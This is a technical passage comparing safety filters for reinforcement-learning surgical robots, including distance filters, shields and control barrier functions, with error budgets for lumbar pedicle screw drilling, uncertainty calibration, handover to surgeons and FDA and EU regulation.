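If there is no formula for the forbidden region, a program can try to learn h as well. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a set of networks to predict movement and a separate network to represent the barrier. A sensor provides the barrier's training data by labeling nearby states as safe or unsafe. The planner then requires the *expected* value of h at the next step to be at least κ times its current value, where κ corresponds to 1 − αT.

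An expected value can stay positive even if some outcomes are unsafe, so Kaypak and colleagues claim only an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. The limit can be weak. Suppose h starts close to 1, its highest possible value, and normally distributed noise changes it by about 0.02 per step. Over 150 steps with κ = 1, which means h may not fall on average, their formula gives a limit of about 0.4%. With κ = 0.99, which lets h fall by 1% per step, the limit rises to about 38%, though the true probability may be much lower.

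The limit also applies to the region that the network has learned to classify as safe. If the network places the boundary of a vessel 2 mm inside its true edge, an instrument can stay within the learned safe region and still cut the vessel.

### Keeping instruments in view

Barrier functions can also keep instruments in the surgeon's view. In keyhole surgery, a camera called a laparoscope shows the instruments, and losing sight of one is dangerous. *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that moves the laparoscope automatically. Its safe set is a circle in the camera image, and h is the circle's squared radius minus the squared distance from its centre to the instrument.

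The controller uses the discrete-time condition with αT = 0.5, so h can fall by at most half from one step to the next. Suppose the circle has a radius of 100 pixels and the instrument is 60 pixels from the centre. Then h is 100² − 60² = 6,400 and must be at least 3,200 at the next step, which keeps the instrument within 82 pixels of the centre.

Friction and bending in the robot arm make the image move differently than predicted. Wang and colleagues learn these deviations with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that returns both a prediction and its uncertainty. The controller corrects for the predicted deviation and shrinks the circle when the uncertainty is high. In a simulation with errors in the arm's geometry, the instrument stayed in view 61.73% of the time with a controller that had no barrier, 98.97% with the barrier alone, and 99.98% with the barrier and the learned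 correction.

They also tested the full method on a commercial Toumai surgical robot, using three small spheres sewn to a surgical drape in place of lymph nodes. The instruments stayed in view 99.92% of the time over the whole sequence. On the first part of the route, a simpler controller that constantly re-centred the image kept them in view 100% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the barrier method. However, its movement penalty was about 20 times as high and the picture was unsteady. The barrier method keeps the camera still until an instrument approaches the edge of the circle. At 99.92% visibility, a ten-minute task would include about half a second without a full view, which a surgeon can tolerate more easily than an instrument being inside a blood vessel for the same time.

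## Which approach fits which surgical task?

A distance-based filter, a shield and a control barrier function can lead to three different decisions about the same move, even when they use the same measurement. Most of the difference comes from the margin each rule leaves, and the rest from what each filter's model covers.

### One drilling decision under three rules

In the earlier example, the drill is in cancellous bone, the cautious estimate of the safe distance is 1.74 mm, and the policy proposes a 2 mm advance. Suppose all three filters take 1.74 mm as the distance to the boundary.

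- The rule in the SafeRPlan preprint compares 1.74 mm with zero and permits the advance.
- A shield that assumes up to 0.8 mm of motion error compares 1.74 mm with the longest possible advance, 2.8 mm, and blocks the move.
- A discrete-time barrier with α = 0.5 per step lets the distance fall by at most half, so it shortens the advance to 0.87 mm. If the drill can make only whole 2 mm steps, the barrier blocks the move.

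The table shows where each rule would stop a drill that always tries to advance by 2 mm, assuming the distance is exact and there is no motion error.

| Rule | Distance needed for a 2 mm advance | Where the drill ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint's distance rule | 0 mm or more | up to 2 mm past the boundary |
| Shield with 0.8 mm of motion error | more than 2.8 mm | 0.8 to 2.8 mm before the boundary |
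| Barrier with α = 0.5, whole steps only | 4 mm or more | 2 to 4 mm before the boundary |

The shield would block the move in the example even without its allowance for motion error, because 2 mm is more than 1.74 mm. The allowance changes the decision only when the distance is between 2 and 2.8 mm.

The barrier condition alone makes no allowance for motion error. After three shortened steps, the drill is 0.22 mm from the boundary, and the next step is 0.11 mm. With motion errors like those in SafeRPlan's simulator, typically a little over 0.2 mm, about one in three such steps would cross the boundary.

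Subtracting the largest motion error from the distance solves this. Let h = m − λσ − w_max, where m − λσ is the cautious estimate and w_max is the largest motion error. A planned step s reduces h to h − s, so the barrier condition h − s ≥ (1 − α)h simplifies to

s ≤ α(m − λσ − w_max).

With α = 1, this becomes m − λσ ≥ s + w_max, which is the distance rule with an adequate margin. A distance filter with that margin is therefore a simple barrier that lets the drill use all of its remaining distance in one step. A shield applies the same test if the drill does not coast. With 0.8 mm of motion error, the longest permitted step in the example is 0.94 mm if α = 1 and 0.47 mm if α = 0.5. The lower α slows drilling but gives the robot more images and estimates before it reaches the boundary.

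None of this corrects a wrong distance estimate. If the true distance is 0.8 mm, even the shortened step of 0.87 mm causes a breach. A shield or barrier can improve on the distance filter if it has better information, such as a scan taken on the operating table, or if the tool does more than advance in a straight line. A shield can account for a drill that coasts, and a barrier can limit motion in any direction, whereas SafeRPlan's filter considers only the drill's axis.

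### What each filter requires and promises

| | Distance-based filter | Shield | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must know | Many training examples with true distances | The current state and every relevant outcome of each action | A formula for the no-go zone and the effect of each command on it |
| Guarantee | None in the preprint's form; with a margin for the step, no advance causes a breach | The safety rule always holds, or holds with a chosen probability | The tool never leaves the safe set |
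| Main assumptions | The true distance is at least m − λσ, and motion error has a limit | The model leaves out nothing that can happen | Model errors have known limits, a permissible command exists, and the margin covers the time between commands |
| Type of action | A few fixed moves | Usually a few fixed moves | Continuous velocities or forces |
| Computing load | Long training, then one network calculation per step | Heavy calculation beforehand, then a table lookup | A small optimisation problem per step |
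| Fallback | Withdraw | Any action that the shield still permits | The closest permissible command; a separate fallback if none exists |
| Under partial observation | Estimates the hidden distance, but all heads can be wrong together | Has to assume the worst anatomy that fits the image | Has to enlarge the no-go zone by the possible error |

The last row matters most for a planner that sees only part of the anatomy. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a filter's safety can be proved only if the robot observes the state within known error limits, so developers have to verify the perception system as well. Kushwaha and Biron likewise count partial observation among the main obstacles to using barrier functions with learned policies. A distance-based filter can work without a complete view, but it replaces the missing information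 with a prediction that nobody has proved correct.

Researchers increasingly treat these methods as one family. *Safety with Agency* (2025) credits Hsu and colleagues with a single framework for barrier functions, predictive control and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which a robot can still avoid danger if it always makes the best possible move.

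Designers can also combine methods. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts with any barrier function, even an imperfect one, and uses reachability to improve it. This is difficult for a freely moving drill because its position and angles already make five state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues consider Hamilton–Jacobi reachability infeasible for systems with more than four.

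### Tests on shared tasks

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they deal with an unsafe action:

- *Action replacement* substitutes a different action that is known to be safe, much as SafeRPlan's filter substitutes withdrawal.
- *Action projection* chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one, as a barrier filter does.
- *Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as a shield does when it gives the policy a list of safe actions.

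The experiment compared the three ways of correcting an action on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that flew in a vertical plane. All three used the same set of safe states, so the experiment did not compare ways of judging whether an action is safe. It used five learning algorithms to train policies, each from ten random starting points.

Unfiltered policies still violated the safety limits after their training had levelled off, but no filtered policy did. On the drone task, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Projection chooses the closest safe action, which is on the edge of the permitted range and often left few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave its optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the developer already has a barrier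 function or a predictive controller.

This advice may not hold in surgery. The replacement in the main comparison was a random safe action, and few surgeons would accept an instrument that moves randomly near a vessel. Projection keeps the harmless part of the policy's command, so the instrument behaves more predictably. A fixed fallback such as stopping is also predictable, and in the drone and pendulum tests, a fixed safe action combined with a penalty for needing it was among the best options.

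Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre, such as driving to a safe place and staying there. *Model predictive shielding* lets the policy act for one step if the robot could still complete the backup manoeuvre afterwards. *Gatekeeper* makes the same check for many switching times to find the longest period the policy can safely stay in control. A *backup control barrier function* changes the command as little as possible while keeping the robot in states from which the backup manoeuvre would work if started immediately.

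In one test, a robot had to travel along a hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly came through. The robot could hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove on a five-lane road with a moving obstacle in the next lane. The table gives averages over five runs per task. The gatekeeper times are for a version that checks switching times in parallel.

| Filter | Policy in control, hallway | Reached the goal | Policy in control, road | Time per step, hallway / road |
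|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

On the road, the robot reached the goal with all three filters. In the hallway, the two less flexible filters sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but made no progress.

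The same could happen to an instrument that must pass through a gap closing with each breath. If it cannot safely stop or turn back inside the gap, a filter that checks only one step ahead will never let it enter. Gatekeeper could permit the whole passage, but only by relying on a forecast of the breathing motion. If the patient coughs halfway through, the instrument may have no safe retreat. The longer search adds little for a drill that can withdraw at any time.

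These experiments do not show which filter is best for surgery. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, with applications from drones to power grids, and listed no surgical robot. Ao and colleagues compared their distance filter with no filter, and Hu and colleagues did the same for their barrier. Zhang and colleagues state that their haptic study does not establish that the epigraph method is better than barrier filtering. None of these surgical studies directly compares a distance filter, a shield and a barrier, and it is unclear whether any other study does.

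### Should the filter be on during training?

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested how a policy trained with a barrier filter performs once the filter is removed. In their simulation, a disc-shaped robot had to reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles. They trained one policy with the filter, one with a safety reward, one with both and one with neither.

The safety reward had two parts. One subtracted the amount by which the policy's proposed action exceeded the barrier's limit, and the other subtracted up to 1 point depending on how much the filter changed that action. For example, if the limit is 2 mm/s and the policy's proposed approach speed is 5 mm/s, the first part subtracts 3 points and the second nearly 1, before weighting.

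The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Filter on during use | Filter off during use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than the policy with no safety training. During training, the filter corrected the dangerous actions the policy proposed, and the policy was not penalized for proposing them, so it did not learn to avoid them. A surgical policy trained this way would be dangerous if the filter failed.

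With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the safety reward alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the movements in training, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%), which is unlikely to be chance. Filtering also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

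Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter, because humanoids have little computing time and their position estimates are noisy. Computing time is hardly a constraint for a drill that can pause between steps. In their navigation test, leaving the filter on also reduced failures from 7.3% to 1.0% for the policy trained with both.

SafeRPlan does the reverse. It trains with a safety penalty but no filter, then switches the filter on. Yang and colleagues did not test this combination, so their results do not show that it is a mistake. Ao and colleagues left the filter off during training to preserve exploration, and Krasowski and colleagues agree that an unfiltered policy may sometimes learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions. The robot in *CBF-RL* needed less of this experience because a formula supplied the distance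 to every obstacle, whereas SafeRPlan's heads have to learn that distance from examples.

Training in two stages could combine the advantages. The policy and the heads would first learn without the filter. The policy would then continue training with the filter on and receive a penalty whenever the filter blocked a move, which should discourage it from repeating rejected advances. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, adding such a penalty gave the best rewards and the fewest interventions, and even beat the average of the unfiltered policies.

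With PPO, the program should record the move the policy proposed and the penalty, not the filter's substitute. PPO assumes that its training data reflect the policy's own choices. If the filter turns many advances into withdrawals and the program records these as the policy's decisions, the data contain far more withdrawals than the policy would choose. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the substitute made training with action replacement worse, especially with PPO.

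### Drilling rigid bone

Bone drilling suits a learned distance estimate combined with the shield's test for the next step. The drill moves along one axis and can stop between steps, and the bone hardly deforms. The model of the drill's motion can therefore be very simple, and the difficult part is finding the bone's far wall.

If the surgical team scans the patient on the table, the software can measure the distance to the wall in the scan, which makes a shield that tracks only depth practical. The shield's guarantee holds as long as imaging and motion errors stay within their limits. If the robot has only an ultrasound image of the rear surface, a shield may leave much of the bone undrilled. The learned estimate can recover some of that depth, but without the guarantee.

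Masking would suit SafeRPlan's eleven actions better than forced withdrawal. When an advance is too risky, the filter could remove it and let the policy choose between waiting and withdrawing. Allowing the drill to wait would help prevent the loop of advancing and withdrawing. Checking every action takes up to eleven tests per step instead of one, but each test only compares two numbers once the heads have estimated the distance. Krasowski and colleagues found that masking was easy to build and performed well for a small set of fixed actions.

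Neither a depth-only shield nor SafeRPlan's filter accounts for sideways motion. In muscle, a barrier function can protect nearby nerves if imaging shows where they are. Inside the bone, a rigid guide or virtual fixture has to keep the drill on its axis.

### Moving soft tissue

Barrier functions are the most natural choice for retraction, cutting and suturing. These tasks use continuous movements in several directions, and a barrier can slow the dangerous component of a movement while leaving the rest unchanged. A shield is impractical here because soft tissue can take too many shapes. Hu and colleagues' results with the da Vinci Research Kit support this choice, but only for fixed no-go zones whose positions are known.

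In retraction, the instrument must touch and pull the tissue, so distance is often the wrong quantity to limit. A designer can put the barrier on force instead. Suppose the pull must not exceed 1 N and the sensor reads 0.6 N, so h = 0.4 N. With α = 1 per second, the force may rise by at most 0.4 N per second. If each further millimetre of pulling adds 0.2 N, the instrument may pull at up to 2 mm/s.

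The filter can tolerate a large error in the assumed stiffness. If the tissue is twice as stiff as assumed, the force at first rises at 0.8 N per second, but the filter lowers the permitted speed after each new measurement. In this simple model, with a measurement every 0.1 seconds, the force stays within the limit even if the tissue is ten times as stiff. The filter needs a force sensor that reacts quickly. It also assumes that the tissue does not move by itself, so the designer has to add a margin for breathing and heartbeat.

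A force barrier does not protect against damage that builds up over time. Tissue held at 0.9 N for an hour may be damaged by lack of blood even though the force never exceeds the limit. Preventing this requires a budget for the whole operation, like the one for tissue strain.

Shields are useful for enforcing the order of surgical steps. A rule such as "do not cut the vessel before both clips are closed" involves only a few states, so a program can check it completely. A surgical robot could use a shield to decide whether it may cut and a barrier to control how the scissors move. Krasowski makes a similar division for autonomous vehicles, with a small set of fixed actions for high-level decisions and continuous actions where the vehicle needs its full range of movement.

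### Steering catheters and endoscopes

A catheter usually touches the vessel wall, so a barrier that keeps its tip away from the wall would make navigation impossible. It is again better to limit force, to somewhat below the 1.5 N at which Robertshaw and colleagues assumed a vessel may rupture.

The force is harder to control than in retraction because the robot pushes the catheter from outside the body, often a metre or more from the tip. Friction can hold the tip in place while the shaft bends and absorbs the movement. If the robot has pushed 5 mm without moving the tip and the tip then comes free, it may jump forward by several millimetres, even though the last command was for only 1 mm. A barrier that assumes the tip responds immediately to each command would permit that last command.

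A predictive safety filter is a better match because it can include the stored bend in its model and check what could happen over several steps. Its backup plan could be to stop pushing and then pull back slowly. The filter would need a good estimate of the catheter's shape and would have to finish its search before the next command. Kim and colleagues measured promising times of a few milliseconds, but their vehicles had simple models and always responded as predicted. If no accurate model of the catheter is available, a low force limit and short movements under the surgeon's control are safer than a formal guarantee based on false assumptions.

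For an endoscope with a few steering commands, masking could be very simple. A mask could check each new image against Corsi and colleagues' four brightness rules and remove the commands they forbid. Any policy would then satisfy all four rules, so the developer would not have to discard a policy or verify it again after each change. Krasowski describes this as a general advantage of checking actions during use, because the program has to consider only the current state.

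The four rules would not be enough on their own. If all four edges are bright, the mask removes every steering command and leaves only the command to go straight, which could push the tip into the wall. The endoscope would also need a command to stop or withdraw, which the simulated one did not have.

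## What can make a safety filter fail in a real operation?

All of these filters act on a measured or predicted position of the instrument relative to the tissue. Errors in that position accumulate between the ultrasound probe and the drill tip. In a narrow pedicle, the total error can exceed the thickness of the bone on either side of the screw.

### From the ultrasound probe to the drill tip

Bone blocks most of the ultrasound and casts a shadow behind it, so an image often shows only the nearest surface (*US-X Complete*, 2025). When Ao and colleagues simulated this surface, they assumed, rather than measured, a typical error of about 1.5 mm for each point.

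Shape completion software can estimate the hidden part of the bone, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the probe moves. *Shape Completion and Real-Time Visualization in Robotic Ultrasound Spine Acquisitions* (2025) scores the result with the Chamfer distance, which measures the gap between two surfaces, so lower is better. For the top lumbar vertebra, L1, the score was 50.6 after a straight sweep and 14.7 after a zigzag. Refining the network with the patient's own CT scan improved the score at L5 from 20.4 to 6.0. *US-X Complete* instead adds a single X-ray from the side, which shows how deep the vertebra is.

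The robot also has to relate the bone's position to its own. *A Robot-Assisted Surgical System Using a Force-Image Control Method* lists average errors of 0.12 mm for registration, 0.16 mm for calibration, 0.25 mm for optical tracking and 0.05 mm for the robot's repeatability. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(0.12² + 0.16² + 0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.32 mm. The paper also notes that the drill can skid at the entry point, which is often on steeply sloping bone, and a tracking camera cannot prevent this.

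Breathing moves the bone after the robot has measured its position. Han, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Respiratory Motion Prediction Method Based on LSTM-AE with Attention Mechanism*, clamped a marker to the vertebrae of anaesthetised patients lying face down and recorded movement over a range of about 2 mm. A robot can follow the marker, but only with a delay. In a test by Koszulinski and colleagues, the robot was up to 3.3 mm away from a marker moving at 10 mm per second, which implies a delay of a third of a second if delay caused the whole gap. The rib cage typically moves at that speed, but a vertebra moves more slowly. With a range of 2 mm and one breath every four seconds, a vertebra's top speed is about 1.6 mm per second, so the same delay would leave the robot about 0.5 mm behind.

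Prediction can remove most of this error. Han and colleagues trained a network on about 30 seconds of each patient's breathing to predict the position a third of a second ahead. Its largest error along any axis was 0.13 mm. This works because a ventilator keeps the rhythm constant. If the anaesthetist changes the ventilator's settings, the network has to learn the new rhythm.

Drilling also moves the bone. Friedlander, Külling and colleagues (2026) pushed on the vertebrae of a cadaver's neck with 30 N, about the force of placing a screw (*Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*). The third vertebra moved by 2.8 mm and the one above it by 2.0 mm, so a robot tracking a marker on the upper vertebra would miss 0.8 mm of the movement. On average, the missed movement was 0.6 mm with the marker one vertebra away, 1.2 mm at two and 1.5 mm at three. When a second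 robot arm held the vertebra, the missed movement with the marker one vertebra away fell to 0.38 mm. These figures come from one specimen, and the neck is more mobile than the lower back.

### An error budget for a lumbar screw

The table below adds up these errors in millimetres under three sets of assumptions. In the first column, the robot registers the bone in mid-breath, ignores breathing afterwards, and tracks a marker one vertebra away. In the second column, a second arm holds the bone and the robot predicts breathing. In the third column, better imaging also reduces the surface error to 0.5 mm.

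| Error | No correction | Bone held, breathing predicted | Better surface as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone surface | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tracking, calibration and robot | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Breathing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bone pushed by the drill | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total if errors are independent** | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| **Total if all point the same way** | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

If the estimated position of the bone surface is off by 1.5 mm, holding the bone and predicting its movement barely helps, though averaging many surface points can reduce the random part of that error.

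The clearance depends on the vertebra. *Pedicle Morphometry Variations in Individuals with Degenerative Lumbar Spinal Stenosis* gives average pedicle widths for 180 people without the condition, and *Diagnostic Performance of CT-like Images for Lumbar Pedicle Screw Planning* reports support for screws that fill 70 to 80% of the width. For a perfectly centred screw, that leaves the following clearance on each side:

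| Vertebra | Average pedicle width (mm) | Clearance, 70% screw (mm) | Clearance, 80% screw (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| L2 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| L3 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| L4 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| L5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The uncorrected error of 1.9 mm is larger than the clearance everywhere except at L5 with the thinner screw. Even the best-case error of 0.7 mm uses up all the clearance at L1 and L2 with the thicker screw. Some patients have even less clearance. *Lumbar Pedicle Morphometry in the Mexican Population* found an average width of 11.8 mm at L5, which leaves 1.8 mm on each side of a screw 70% as wide as the pedicle. In *A New Electromagnetic Navigation System for Pedicle Screws Placement*, surgeons put 6 mm screws into cadavers whose L1 pedicles averaged 6.2 mm wide, leaving about 0.1 mm on each side. Across all lumbar levels, 3 of the 20 screws went more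 than 2 mm through the pedicle wall.

The error budget is rough because it mixes averages with maximum values and treats every error as sideways. In a patient lying face down, breathing mainly raises and lowers the spine. With L1's average pedicle angle of 16.8°, a 2 mm rise shifts the bone by 1.9 mm along the drill and only 0.6 mm across it, so it affects the hole's depth more than its clearance from the side walls.

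Still, the total is plausible. *Robot-assisted pedicle screw placement by using optical navigation* cites an average deviation of 2.2 mm for neck screws guided by a robot with CT images. Surgeons can get good grades despite errors this large because the Gertzbein-Robbins scale allows a breach of up to 2 mm. For example, a screw 1.9 mm off centre at L1 goes 0.8 mm through the wall, which is grade B.

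### A filter can follow its rule and still permit harm

Suppose a conservative estimate puts the safe distance for a drill at 3 mm, and the policy proposes a 2 mm advance. The filter adds 0.8 mm for motion error and permits the move because the total of 2.8 mm is less than 3 mm. But the bone has risen 1 mm towards the drill since the last image, so the true distance is 2 mm, and the drill reaches or crosses the boundary about half the time.

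The five heads of SafeRPlan's filter would give no warning here, because the image was ordinary, their predictions agreed, and the bone moved afterwards. The caution factor λ multiplies only the disagreement between the heads, so the developer has to subtract tracking error and delay separately. With an extra allowance of 1 mm, the filter would require a distance of 3.8 mm and would block the move. A shield or a control barrier function needs the same allowance, because a proof about a modelled vertebra does not apply to a real one 1 mm away from it.

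Unfamiliar anatomy is harder to allow for. If a patient's vertebra has an unusual rear surface, perhaps after earlier surgery, the five heads' predictions may differ and the filter may restrict the robot more. If only the hidden front is unusual, all five heads predict the usual depth, so there is no warning of the error. This may be one reason SafeRPlan's safe rate fell on people who were not in its training data.

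A filter can also fail when a network represents an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The researchers trained a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how each action changes the code. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted the outcome of such an entry, the car's predicted position jumped out of the region to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

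### Calibrating the threshold on held-out cases

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. An ensemble of networks predicts the next code, and each network gives a range of likely values instead of a single one. The uncertainty of a proposed action is

u = spread of all the predictions combined − average spread of each prediction,

where entropy, a standard statistical quantity, measures the spread. If all the networks predict the same wide range, the movement is noisy but well understood, and u is zero. If they predict narrow ranges in different places, they lack knowledge, and u is high. The filter blocks an action if u exceeds a threshold, or if the world model predicts that the robot could no longer avoid failure afterwards. It then substitutes an action from a fallback policy, trained to stay away from both known failures and uncertain situations.

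The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses cases left out of training. For their robot arm, Seo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They set aside 30 recorded attempts.
2. For each attempt, they found the value that u stayed below in 90% of the steps.
3. They sorted these 30 values and took the 28th smallest as the threshold. The rank is 0.9 × (30 + 1) = 27.9, rounded up.

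If a new attempt comes from the same source as the 30, there is at least a 90% chance that u stays below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. This is because the new attempt's value is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 28 is 28/31, or 90.3%.

That probability is an average over all the sets of 30 attempts the researchers might have recorded, so it can be lower for a particular set. Seo and colleagues' formula implies that about one set in twenty would produce a threshold that covers at most 80% of new attempts.

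In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions. One version of the filter measured uncertainty by the spread of the networks' average predictions, which is close to what SafeRPlan does with its five heads.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
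| No uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Uncertainty u as defined above | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures but left far more attempts unfinished, because it also reacted to ordinary noise. Even with the best-performing filter, one attempt in five failed.

In the physical test, the arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 720 attempts, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays without the uncertainty check and in 8% with it. However, the blocks were always arranged in the same way. Seo and colleagues say that the filter cannot reliably protect a tower with a different arrangement, though it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar.

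The guarantee also limits only false alarms in familiar situations, not missed dangers. If all the networks are confidently wrong, u is low and the filter permits the action. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

For a drill, a developer could obtain a more useful guarantee because the simulator supplies the true safe distance. The developer would measure how much the heads overestimate this distance in patients left out of training, and record the largest overestimate for each patient. With 19 such patients, there is a 19/20, or 95%, probability that a new patient's largest overestimate will be no greater than the largest of the 19. If the largest of the 19 is 3.1 mm, the filter would subtract 3.1 mm from every estimate, in addition to its allowances for the step and for motion.

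The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of patients, not the number of drilling attempts. With five patients, it can be at most 5/6, or 83%, even if they provide a thousand attempts. A 99% guarantee requires 99 patients. All of them must be separate from the training patients, and SafeRPlan's simulator contained five people in total.

A threshold calibrated on healthy adults has no guarantee of working for a patient from a different group, such as one with severe spinal curvature, however many healthy adults were in the calibration data. Even within one group, 95% coverage is an average across patients. The filter could cover every patient with ordinary anatomy and none of the 5% with a hidden abnormality.

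### Stopping, withdrawing and handing over

A filter must also respond to the problems it detects. Seo and colleagues' filter carries out the policy's action if that seems safe, and otherwise the fallback action. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for a person. The researchers warn that without the option to halt, the filter could make a dangerous situation worse. In the Jenga test, the arm kept working when they changed the target block's colour, and halted when the camera image differed greatly from the training data.

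A drill halfway through a pedicle is harder to stop safely than an arm beside a tower of blocks, because the bone moves by up to 2 mm with each breath. If the arm holds the drill rigidly in place, the bone presses against it, but if the arm follows the bone, it depends on the same tracking that may have caused the alarm. It might be better to switch off the drill's rotation and let the arm give way, so that the bone carries the drill along. The rotation has to stop because a bit that keeps turning in one place heats the bone.

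Withdrawing the drill risks bleeding from a punctured vessel. It also depends on tracking, because the hole has to be where the robot last measured it. If the vertebra has shifted sideways by 1 mm, the drill scrapes one wall on the way out and widens the hole.

Handing control to the surgeon avoids a fixed choice between these two actions. But the surgeon then takes over at the hardest moments of the operation, after a period with little to do. The surgeon may also have no more information than the planner, since an ultrasound image that the network misinterprets does not show a person the front of the bone either. The drill would therefore have to stop before the surgeon took over, and the surgeon would probably need an X-ray first.

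Frequent false alarms make this worse. A threshold calibrated like the one for the robot arm may trigger a false alarm in up to 10% of ordinary attempts. If alarms are independent, up to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of ordinary four-screw operations could have at least one. Surgeons who have seen many false alarms are likely to respond less carefully to a real one.

Shahid and colleagues found no robot that had acted autonomously under reinforcement learning in a living patient, so their 220 studies contain no evidence of how surgeons take over from such a robot during an operation. The nearest evidence comes from shared control. In Zhang and colleagues' haptic test, one of the learned policies pushed against the human operator for almost all of the time when both were applying a noticeable force. That suggests a robot should completely stop pushing before the surgeon takes over. Koszulinski and colleagues'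 design avoids a sudden handover because the surgeon holds the drill throughout and feels the resistance of the bone.

### What regulators require

In the United States, a learned drill planner would go through the same routes as other medical devices: the manufacturer either shows that it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market, or applies for approval of a new kind of device. The two-armed robot that Friedlander and colleagues tested has FDA clearance. They counted errors above 2 mm or 2° as clinically relevant, and none of the 36 screws placed with the robot's stabilisation exceeded either limit, though one author works for the manufacturer. A 2 mm error would be almost twice the space beside a 70% screw at L1, in the lower back.

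The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 also lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* for software that will change after clearance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each change and the effect on risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This matters for SafeRPlan, which performed best when its policy was trained on the patient's own anatomy. Each operation would then use a new network, so the manufacturer would presumably have to validate the training procedure as well as its results. Draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe their training data and report performance in relevant patient groups.

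Shahid and colleagues call for closer alignment with two international standards. IEC 62304 covers the development of medical software and requires the most thorough documentation and testing where a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. ISO 14971 covers risk management and puts designs that make the harm impossible first, safeguards second, and warnings third. A mechanical stop on the drill would therefore rank above a learned filter, and the filter above an alarm.

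In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent body has to assess it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need such an assessment. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs and use training data that sufficiently represent the intended patients, which data from five adults would hardly do.

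These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main safety law for a system like SafeRPlan.

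The AI Act also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. For a drill inside a pedicle, the manufacturer would have to define that state in advance, including whether the drill stays in the bone, whether the arm follows the patient's breathing and who decides when to pull the drill out.
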